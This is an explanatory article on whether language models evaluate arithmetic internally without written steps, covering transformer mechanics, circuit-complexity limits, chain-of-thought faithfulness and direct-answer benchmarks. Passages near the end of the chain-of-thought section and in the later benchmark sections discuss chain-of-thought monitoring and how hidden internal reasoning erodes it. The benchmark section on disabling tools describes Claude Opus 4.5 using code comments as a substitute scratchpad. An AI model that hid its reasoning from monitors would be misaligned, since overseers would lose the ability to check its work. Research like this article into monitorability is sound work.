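# Whether language models evaluate arithmetic and algebra internally, without writing the steps

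## What does it mean to evaluate an expression without writing the steps?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. It produces longer text by repeating the computation, adding its latest output to the input each time. It has no built-in calculator, but a capable model given the line "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" will often continue with the correct answer, 49, without writing any intermediate steps. The line comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, where it has "calc:" in front. Claude Opus 4.5 answers it correctly.

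A person working on paper would compute 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. The numbers 21 and 42 are intermediate values, which the ordinary method requires but which appear in neither the question nor the answer. If the network also computes them in its internal state and uses them to reach 49, it performs implicit evaluation. It might instead reach 49 without ever computing 21 or 42. The output is "49" in both cases, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the network gets from the equals sign to the answer.

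### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which receive tokens rather than characters or quantities. A preliminary step splits the text into these tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or digits, and model families split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), Qwen models have one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. A Qwen model therefore receives 17 as a 1 followed by a 7, while a newer Llama model receives it as a single symbol with no visible relation to 16 or 18.

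Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in a small model and can be tens of thousands long in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of a residual stream, in which every token position has one such vector and each layer of the network reads it and adds to it. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

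A layer has two parts. With h for the vector at one position, and leaving out some details of the formulas in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, it computes

h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. Attention moves information between positions. It gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, which depends on how well a "query" vector from the current position matches a "key" vector from the other, and then sums transformed copies of all those vectors in proportion to their weights. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. For the sum in brackets, attention could bring "4" and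 "plus" to the position of 17, and a feed-forward block there could turn the combination into 21. Training does not oblige a network to split the job this way, but the parts allow it.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If 49 gets the highest score, it is the model's most likely continuation.

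*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the parts of the network communicate only through the residual stream. So if a later layer uses 21 in any way, the stream must contain some trace of it, and researchers look for that trace there with tools for reading internal states.

Information in the stream can move only forward along the text and upward through the layers. At "17" the network already has the information needed to compute 21, and at "2" it has the information needed to compute 42. Only the last position, the equals sign, has access to the whole prompt, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls such a position the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input. If a feed-forward block in layer 30 produces 21, the doubling can happen only in layer 31 or later. Each network has a fixed number of layers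 (GPT-3 has 96), which limits how many such steps it can perform in sequence.

### How many forward passes make one answer?

A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers, ending in a prediction of the next token. In the standard procedure, as described in *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026), the network processes all prompt positions in parallel rather than from left to right. For every position and layer, it stores the vectors that attention will need later. It then produces one token at a time, and each new token goes through every layer with access to the stored vectors of everything before it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the prompt can be processed in parallel because all its tokens are available at the start, whereas generated tokens must be produced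 one at a time because each depends on the ones before it.

Researchers often say that a model answers "in a single forward pass" or "in its head". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the second phrase for reasoning during the forward pass, as opposed to thinking out loud. "Single forward pass" is exact for a Llama model that prints 49 as one token. A Qwen model needs at least two passes because it prints the 4 and the 9 as separate tokens. It can need a third because its tokenizer also gives the space before a digit its own token, as *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) notes.

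The model therefore runs through all its layers again to produce the 9, with the 4 now part of its input. How much this helps depends on the sum. If the final 7 were an 8, the total would be 50, and a carry from the last column would change the first digit. The model would then have to work out much of the sum before printing any digit. "Direct answer" is a safer term than "single pass". It means an answer given immediately after the question, with no written working or tools, however many passes its digits take.

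### Four ways to reach the right number

A model that gives a correct answer without writing the steps may have recalled the answer rather than calculated it. For example, the factorial of 5, written 5!, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and this equation appears in many textbooks and web pages. A model that has memorized that 5! is 120 can answer without multiplying, so a correct answer of 120 is, on its own, very weak evidence of calculation.

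A statistical shortcut relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues discuss the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A network could complete it by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to follow "capital" and "Dallas" with "Austin", without using Texas. Similarly, if most exercises asking for a polynomial's value at a given point came from lessons on roots, the answer would often be 0, and a model that always guessed 0 would do well on those exercises without evaluating anything.

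Partial heuristics are harder to picture, because together they do real arithmetic, but no single rule completes it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics" and use 226 − 68 as their running example. One rule might favour every result between 150 and 180, and another might favour results that end in 8. Neither can find 158 alone, but if each rule adds a little to the scores of the tokens it favours, enough rules together can give 158 the highest total. Such a bag may well solve problems that never occurred in the training text without containing anything that resembles column subtraction.

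A network can also compute through intermediate values, which is implicit evaluation in the strict sense. It produces 21, uses it to produce 42, and uses that to produce 49. The answer must depend on the 21, because a network could contain that value and still get its answer another way. If someone changed the 21 to 22 inside a network that computes through intermediate values, it should answer 51.

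Testing a model on an unusual input helps rule out memorised answers, but it is rather poor at ruling out a large collection of rules of thumb. For example, the polynomial 3x² − 5x + 11 equals 1,483 at x = 23. A model has probably not seen that fact often enough to store it, and a habit of guessing 0 would give the wrong answer. But the model could still use heuristics to narrow down the answer. The leading term is 3 × 529, so the result must be somewhere near 1,500, and the last digits of the terms (7 − 5 + 1) show that it ends in 3. That leaves few candidates besides 1,473, 1,483 and 1,493.

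The categories also overlap in practice. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model. One category can also occur inside another. A network that passes from 21 to 42 to 49 might get the 21 by recalling 4 + 17 = 21 as a stored fact or by assembling it from rules about size and last digit. "Computation through intermediate values" describes how the operations are connected, not how the network carries out each one.

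### Finding a value and rewriting an expression

The polynomial 3x² − 5x + 11 can also be written as (3x − 5)x + 11. Changing one form into the other is symbolic rewriting, as are expanding brackets, factoring and cancelling. Rewriting produces another expression without substituting a number for x. Evaluation substitutes a number and produces a value; for example, x = 23 gives 1,483. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so a factoring test is poor evidence of whether it can evaluate expressions without writing the steps.

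Rewriting an expression can change the intermediate values needed to evaluate it. Evaluating 3 × 23² − 5 × 23 + 11 = 1,483 term by term produces 529, 1,587 and 115. Evaluating it as 23 × (3 × 23 − 5) + 11 produces 69, 64 and 1,472. A researcher who searched a network for 529 and found nothing could not conclude that the network had skipped the calculation, since it might have used the other form. Rewriting can also remove most of the arithmetic. For example, 50!/48! cancels to 50 × 49 = 2,450, so there is no need to compute 50!.

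### Chain of thought, and two senses of "faithful"

Like the person with the pencil, a model can write intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can ask for one ("think step by step") and that developers can train models to write one unasked. For the running example, it might read "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49".

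Writing the steps changes what the network has to do. Once the model has written 21, that number is part of the input and is available from the bottom layer of the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) stresses that in a transformer, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the written tokens. The chain therefore serves as working memory, and *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) calls this reuse of written results the "scratchpad effect". The model still does some arithmetic internally, because when the chain reaches "4 + 17 =", it has to produce the sum directly, though this is easier than evaluating the whole expression.

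Most readers will assume that those three equations show how the model got 49. The equations are called faithful if they do, but "faithful" can mean two different things.

One claim is that the answer depends causally on the written steps. If it does, changing the 42 in the chain to 43 and letting the model continue should change its answer from 49 to 50. If the model still answers 49, the answer didn't depend on that step and came from the prompt by some other path. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this property necessity and note that establishing it requires intervening on the chain, not just reading transcripts.

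The other claim is that the steps are complete, meaning that they record everything that mattered. Jia and colleagues frame this in terms of information, saying that an observer who has the chain should learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Barez and colleagues ask that the chain disclose all the critical causes of the conclusion, but sensibly don't require it to list every internal operation. A chain may be complete enough even if it omits how the network added 4 and 17, but not if it omits a decisive hint in the prompt.

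Neither property implies the other. If the prompt also mentions that a professor guessed 49, the model may write out its three equations and give an answer that depends on both the written 42 and the professor's guess. The steps are then incomplete even though the answer depends on them, because the equations never mention the guess. Correctness is a separate matter. Checking that the three equations are true and lead to 49 shows that they are enough to justify the answer, but not that they produced it. A chain with a mistake in it can also be a faithful record of a computation that went wrong.

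This matters to a reader who treats the working as evidence about the model, for instance to find out where an error arose or to predict what the model will do with the next problem. It matters little to someone who only wants to know whether 49 is right, because the soundness of the working doesn't depend on where it came from. In a sample of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that deal with chain of thought, Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 rest a central claim on the written steps as an explanation of the model's behaviour. Developers of AI systems can also have a monitor read the chain for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues argue that the case for such monitoring is strongest where a task is too hard to do without writing, and they expect fewer tasks to meet that condition as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their internal states. By October 2026,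 *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) had described advances in answering without a chain of thought as already casting doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring, though it also argues that developers can train models to keep their written reasoning informative.

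## What can a fixed number of layers compute in principle?

Independent steps of a calculation can run in the same layer, but a step that uses another's result must run in a later one. The number of layers required therefore depends less on the total number of operations than on the calculation's serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain in which each operation uses the result of the one before.

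### Seven multiplications or three rounds

Someone working out 8! from left to right gets 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040 and finally 40,320. That takes seven multiplications, and each one needs the previous product, so the serial depth is seven. But a product comes out the same however one groups its factors, and pairing them up gives

Round 1: 1 × 2 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12, 5 × 6 = 30, 7 × 8 = 56

Round 2: 2 × 12 = 24, 30 × 56 = 1,680

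Round 3: 24 × 1,680 = 40,320

This still takes seven multiplications, but the serial depth is now three. Each round halves the number of factors, so a product of 1,000 numbers needs ten rounds, compared with 999 steps when multiplying from left to right.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes such calculations as computation graphs, in which every value is a node and arrows run from an operation's inputs to its result. It defines "reasoning depth" as the longest path from an input to any value in the graph, and average parallelism as the number of nodes divided by that depth. The graph for 8! has 15 nodes (eight factors and seven products), so the average parallelism is about 2 if the factors are multiplied from left to right (depth 7) and 5 if they are multiplied in pairs (depth 3). Because the graph depends on the method of calculation, 8! has no single reasoning depth.

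Polynomials offer the same choice. Take 2x³ + 3x² − 5x + 11 at x = 4. Horner's rule rewrites it as ((2x + 3)x − 5)x + 11 and works outwards from the innermost bracket: 8, 11, 44, 39, 156, 167. Those are six operations in strict sequence. The alternative is to compute the powers separately:

Round 1: 4 × 4 = 16, 2 × 4 = 8, 5 × 4 = 20

Round 2: 8 × 16 = 128, 3 × 16 = 48, 11 − 20 = −9

Round 3: 128 + 48 = 176

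Round 4: 176 − 9 = 167

This takes eight operations instead of six, but only four rounds. The gap widens with the degree. At degree 100, Horner's rule needs 200 steps in a row, while computing the powers separately takes about 15 rounds. Although Horner's rule is the better method for a person working by hand, it is probably worse for a machine that has operations to spare but few layers.

### TC0, NC1 and where transformers fall

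To prove limits on what transformers can compute, theorists compare them with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates that work on bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit per length and ask how size and depth grow with input length.

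The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. Constant depth means the number of levels doesn't depend on the input length, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1. For example, a gate that checks for at most three ones outputs 0 on 110011, which has four. A threshold gate can take any number of inputs, so a single one can determine whether most of the input bits are 1, which circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot do with only AND, OR and NOT gates.

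NC1 allows more depth than TC0 but weaker gates. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) describes its functions as those of bounded Boolean circuits with logarithmic depth and polynomial size. "Bounded" means each gate takes only a few inputs, usually two. "Logarithmic" means doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of levels. A tree of two-input gates can compute the output of a threshold gate within that depth, so everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Whether NC1 contains anything more is an open problem.

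*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it uses "log precision". This means that, for an input of n tokens, each value inside the network can use a number of bits proportional to log n.

The proof replaces the network with a circuit, piece by piece. A function of c × log n bits has about n^c possible inputs, which is polynomial in n, so a circuit with three levels can store the whole function as a lookup table. For n = 1,024 tokens and 20-bit values, the table has about a million rows. Each transformer layer needs three such tables: one to compare pairs of positions, one to weight the vectors and one for the feed-forward part. It also needs two sums over all positions, each of which threshold gates can compute in a constant number of levels, s. A layer therefore takes 9 + 2s levels,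 and a network with d layers becomes a circuit with 3 + (9 + 2s)d levels, a depth that doesn't depend on n.

Besides a fixed number of layers and log precision, the theorem assumes that the network's internal functions use at most about as much memory as their inputs occupy, and that the model does not take its own earlier output as input. The theorem therefore covers a single forward pass but not a written chain of thought. The precision assumption looks fairly safe, because real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

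Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, which makes it quick to train but leaves few steps in sequence. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar limit.

### Long products are shallow

A network of fixed depth can compute a long product, even though multiplying the factors in pairs takes more rounds as the list grows. William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington proved in 2002 that multiplying a whole list of numbers ("iterated multiplication") is in TC0. Their method turns the product into a sum, which threshold gates handle well.

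The remainder of 8! on division by 11 can be computed by adding exponents. Each number from 1 to 10 is the remainder of some power of 2. For example, 3 corresponds to 2⁸, because 256 leaves remainder 3. The exponents for the numbers 1 to 8 are 0, 1, 8, 2, 4, 9, 7 and 3. Multiplying powers of 2 means adding their exponents, and these add up to 34. The remainders repeat every ten powers, so 2³⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2⁴ = 16, which is 5. Dividing 8! = 40,320 by 11 directly also gives remainder 5. The procedure looks up the exponents in parallel, adds them and looks up the result, so a longer list of factors would not add a step.

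Doing the same for 13, 17 and 19 gives remainders 7, 13 and 2. The only number below 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189 with all four remainders is 40,320. Turning remainders back into ordinary digits is the harder part of the proof, but it can also be done in constant depth. Evaluating a polynomial at a whole number needs only products followed by one sum, so it is also in TC0.

The result applies to factors listed in the input, whereas the prompt "1000!" has only five characters and its value has 2,568 digits. A single pass can't print that many digits, although a direct answer may use one pass for each token. TC0 is also an upper limit for transformers, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether transformers can compute everything in the class. They construct a transformer that can run any TC0 circuit if the prompt contains a description of the circuit. These results therefore don't rule out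 computing a factorial or a polynomial in one pass, but they don't prove that an ordinary transformer can do it.

### Nested brackets may not be

Regrouping works for 8! because the expression contains only one kind of operation. In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, moving the brackets changes the value. Combining the operations before the starting number is known can still shorten such a chain. "Double it and add 7" turns x into 2x + 7. If the next instruction is "triple it and add 1", the two together turn x into 6x + 22. At x = 21 this gives 148, the same as 49 × 3 + 1. Combining neighbouring instructions in pairs halves their number each round, and related rearrangements bring any nested expression down to logarithmic depth. That depth still grows with the length of the expression, so these methods don't show that constant depth is enough.

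In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two such tasks, evaluating an expression with brackets and the four basic operations, and solving m linear equations in m unknowns. They did all arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that each value is one token from a short list. Any difficulty must then come from the structure of the problem rather than from long numbers.

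They proved that, if TC0 and NC1 are different, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can solve either task at every input length by answering directly, even if its width grows polynomially with that length.

Logical formulas can be rewritten as arithmetic expressions. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" is A × B, "not A" is 1 − A, and "A or B" is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). Anything that evaluates nested arithmetic can therefore evaluate nested logical formulas. That problem is NC1-complete, meaning that a TC0 solution to it would yield TC0 solutions to everything in NC1. Feng and colleagues also use a reduction from an NC1-complete problem for linear equations. They stress that neither task takes much computation in the ordinary sense. The transformer is limited by how poorly the work divides into parts that can be done simultaneously.

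The result depends on TC0 being different from NC1, which nobody has yet proved. This needs checking because AI systems have settled several old problems in complexity theory in 2026. In November, *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) still treated a separation of the two classes as something to be found. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's list of results from an internal OpenAI model, had forty families of papers in theoretical computer science as of October 7, none of which included this separation.

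The AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, from late November, concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers rather than handle bits. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ but are a long way from proving it. No one knows whether TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems known to need exponential time, if a separate circuit may be chosen for each input length.

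### What written steps add

Feng and colleagues also proved that the barrier disappears once the model may write. A transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a width that does not depend on the length of the problem can evaluate expressions of any chosen length. Four layers are enough for the linear equations. (The weights may grow with the problem size, so this isn't quite one network for all lengths.)

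In the chain of thought for arithmetic, each line carries out one operation and copies the rest. For example, (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 becomes 21 * 2 + 7, then 42 + 7, then 49. Each pass through the model has to find the next operation, then either look up its result or copy a symbol, which five layers can do. For systems of linear equations, the written steps follow Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time from all but one of the equations.

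Because the model reads back what it has written, its "effective depth", as Feng and colleagues call it, grows in proportion to the length of the chain of steps and is not limited to the number of layers. With enough steps, a transformer can solve P-complete problems, the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Proofs of this kind have often relied on idealised networks, such as ones with "hard" attention, which uses only the best-matching positions, or with numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) analyses networks that use softmax attention, as real models do, and round their internal values.

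They show that such a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the machine takes t steps, the transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to t plus the length of the input. Each step becomes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, and extra tokens keep track of position. Longer computations need a larger network, but its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the longest run it must handle. A common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. An earlier construction with softmax attention kept the network's size fixed, but needed exponentially many tokens.

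They also analyse a variant in which the model periodically writes a summary and continues from that alone. The context then grows with the memory the computation needs rather than with its running time. In their experiments on Sudoku, small models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, but models of the same size with one continuous chain failed beyond a certain length. Making those models bigger helped, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This fits their theorem better than the older theorems, which would lead one to expect more precision to help.

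### Why short expressions are a different matter

These results have little bearing on whether a large model can compute (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without writing the steps. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their negative results hold for "large enough" inputs and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small. Similarly, the theorem of Feng and colleagues shows that, for a fixed number of layers and a fixed rule for how the width may grow, the network fails at some input length. The theorem does not specify that length, which could be fifty symbols or fifty billion.

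Deep models may handle long inputs before their fixed depth becomes a limit. The contested gap is between constant and logarithmic depth, and logarithms grow slowly. An input of a million symbols takes only twenty rounds of pairing. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a transformer can recognise any regular language without written steps if its depth grows with the logarithm of the maximum length. A regular language is a set of strings that a device with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Some regular languages are NC1-complete, so a network of constant depth presumably cannot recognise them for inputs of every length, but a moderate number of extra layers is enough up to any chosen length.

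A round of arithmetic may take several layers, though. Dziri and colleagues break even 7 × 49 into one-digit products, sums, remainders and carries, and 24 × 1,680 involves more of these steps. If, for illustration, each multiplication took ten layers, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers could compute 8! in pairs (30 layers) or from left to right (70). It could compute 12! only in pairs, because eleven multiplications in a row would take 110 layers. What a real model can compute depends on how many layers each operation takes and whether the model has learned the arrangement that needs fewer layers, and we can't determine either from complexity classes.

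An asymptotic theorem can have no practical effect. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles need exponential time. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of the paper's two algorithms is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the theorem doesn't help with any puzzle that someone might want to solve.

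### Expressible does not mean learned

The positive results are limited too, because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Brösamle and Eckstein say that expressivity does not generally imply learnability. They give regular languages as a case where their own theorem is too optimistic, because transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

Multiplying two numbers is a good test because it is in TC0, so the theory doesn't rule it out. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with direct answers. The numbers had up to four digits, and the product of the two digit counts was at most nine, so the training included three digits by three but not four by three. The model was almost perfect on new questions of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it on written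 working gave the same pattern. The team then continued the direct-answer training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, and performance on larger numbers did not improve. The experiment shows a network failing at something that circuit theory permits, but it doesn't show what current models can learn, because GPT-3 is an old model and this was one way of training it.

This makes it hard to interpret a model's failure to solve a problem without writing the steps. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their own tasks and found that direct answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on written steps learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than those in training. They take this as confirmation of their theory, but the theory predicts failure only at some unspecified length, and the models failed at the modest lengths tested. Difficulty in learning the tasks explains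 these failures at least as well as having too few layers.

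## How much mathematics can models do when they must answer at once?

Researchers measure how much mathematics a real model can do without writing the steps, because complexity theory doesn't settle the question. They give the model problems, stop it from writing anything before the answer, and count how often the answer is right.

### Building a direct-answer test

Most chat models write out some working unless something prevents it, so testers usually start by instructing them not to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a September test of an OpenAI model ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), put the same instruction before every question: the model was not to plan, verify or use scratch space, and was to give the final answer "as the very first token" of its reply.

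Testers often add a few example questions with bare answers, such as "12 × 11 − 5 = 127". These show the model the format, so that a model that can solve the problem isn't marked wrong for starting its reply with a word like "The". If the provider's interface allows it, testers can also write the start of the model's reply, such as "Answer:", so that a number is the natural continuation. A limit on output tokens cuts off any explanation. The limit has to suit the tokenizer, since a three-digit answer is one token for some models and three or four for others.

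Many current models write a hidden chain of thought before the visible reply, and the tester has to switch it off in the settings. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) did this in *The Depth Ceiling* by setting the "reasoning effort" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to none. The Astra testers set reasoning effort to low and then checked the count of hidden reasoning tokens, which was zero in all 71,000 samples of one series of runs. A tester who skips this check may be measuring written reasoning that is merely hidden.

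Tests of how much mathematics models can do without writing the steps must also disable tools. With its thinking disabled but a Python tool available, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote long comments in its code, printed something trivial and started again. The comments served as a chain of thought, and the model's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, barely fell.

### Greenblatt's time horizon

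In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), tested models on a set of easy mathematics problems and turned their scores into a "time horizon". METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had introduced this method for longer tasks. Each problem gets an estimate of how long a person would need for it. The tester then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the human time increases, and the 50% horizon is the time at which the curve passes through 50%. The curve can take the form

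P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. If h were 3.5 minutes and b were 1, the model would solve 78% of one-minute problems and 26% of ten-minute problems. So the horizon isn't a wall. A model fails on some problems well below it and solves some well above it.

Greenblatt estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Both figures describe the models of late 2025, and newer models have surpassed them. Repeating the problem in the prompt also raised scores substantially.

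### What a human minute measures

The 3.5 minutes describes the problems rather than the model's running time, since a forward pass usually takes a fraction of a second.

The human solving times are estimates from Opus 4.5 rather than measurements. Greenblatt asked the model, with its thinking switched on, how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American invitational contest for strong school students. Greenblatt considers the estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer real timings. If every estimate were twice the true time, the horizon would shrink to 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay at nine months because the ratios between models would not change. The doubling time is therefore somewhat more reliable than the horizon, although an error that grew with difficulty would distort both.

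A horizon measured in human minutes also can't be converted into serial depth, because those minutes include reading the question, finding an approach, remembering a formula and doing sums on paper. Someone who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time needs several minutes, but someone who knows that the total is 100 × 101 / 2 needs only a few seconds. A network that has learned many formulas may solve some twenty-minute problems in a few steps and still fail on a one-minute problem that requires a long calculation in which each step depends on the last.

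The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, likewise calls its own horizons for cybersecurity tasks inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. After revising its own pool of tasks, METR (2026) stressed how much depends on which tasks one means to measure. A horizon for easy contest problems may not apply to factorials or systems of equations.

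### From 6 minutes to about 40

AISI published newer figures in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Without writing out the steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is good at mathematics contests about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). None of the models AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. These times are again estimates of difficulty, but they use a different reference student from Greenblatt's, so it is better to compare AISI's two figures with each other. At one doubling every nine months, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years.

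The September test of Astra covered 37 benchmarks. For some of these, the table shows the share of direct answers that were correct, next to the results of the older GPT-5.5.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

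The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Astra got its own, stricter instruction and one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5 got eight attempts at each. The testers say the new instruction helped elicit answers without reasoning, but they don't think it harms the analysis. The instruction may explain part of the rise from 39% to 77%, but probably not most of it.

The competition problems are labeled "ryan_math", which suggests they come from Greenblatt's work. On these 897 problems alone, Astra's 50% horizon is about 24 minutes, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41 minutes.

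A single horizon for all subjects is much less certain. The testers' fit to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave 150 minutes, but the curve was so flat (b is about 0.28) that doubling the length of a problem lowers the odds of success by only about a sixth. When a curve is this flat, changing a few results can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%. The suite had too few long tasks to locate that point precisely, so the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Their final estimate was "probably around 15-40 mins".

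One reader objected that nothing in the data supports the zeros. That seems right to me for the shorter imaginary tasks, and the fitted number depends heavily on invented results.

The 80% horizon varied less, from 1 minute without the imaginary tasks to 1.5 minutes with them. Astra is therefore reliable only on problems that take a person about a minute. It also solves roughly half of some much longer problems, though nobody has measured well how long those take a person.

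Even so, the change was faster than the testers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the horizon would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) offer part of an explanation in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity. A base model is the network after its first and longest stage of training, on predicting text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Developers try to lower perplexity anyway, so their models get better at answering directly even if no one is aiming for that. This improvement also makes the models harder to monitor.

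Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the report is correct, zero reasoning tokens still means that Astra wrote no working, but a single forward pass may involve many more sequential steps than the model's number of distinct layers suggests.

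### Two steps can be too many

Much smaller models fail at tasks that look far easier than a contest problem. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of text. The models had up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then read three statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and three such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to complete a sentence with Bob's year of birth. This takes two lookups, from Bob to Ann and from Ann to 1987.

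Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements. The same models did well on standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn the two-step question and then, presumably, to fail at three steps.

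Xu and colleagues looked for the limit in stronger models, using a task that is hard to solve by guessing. Suppose a prompt lists the links 1–5, A–4, 9–2, A–7, 4–9 and 7–1, and asks for the first node after A on the path to 5. Two paths leave A, one through 4 and one through 7, and the links from A don't show which one leads to 5. The model has to trace the route back from 5 to 1 and from 1 to 7. Longer paths require more steps, and the model is allowed to output only the first node, so it has to do the tracing internally.

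A transformer with eight layers, trained from scratch, learned to handle paths of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in the prompt. The criterion was lenient. A model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches, even if it was unreliable.

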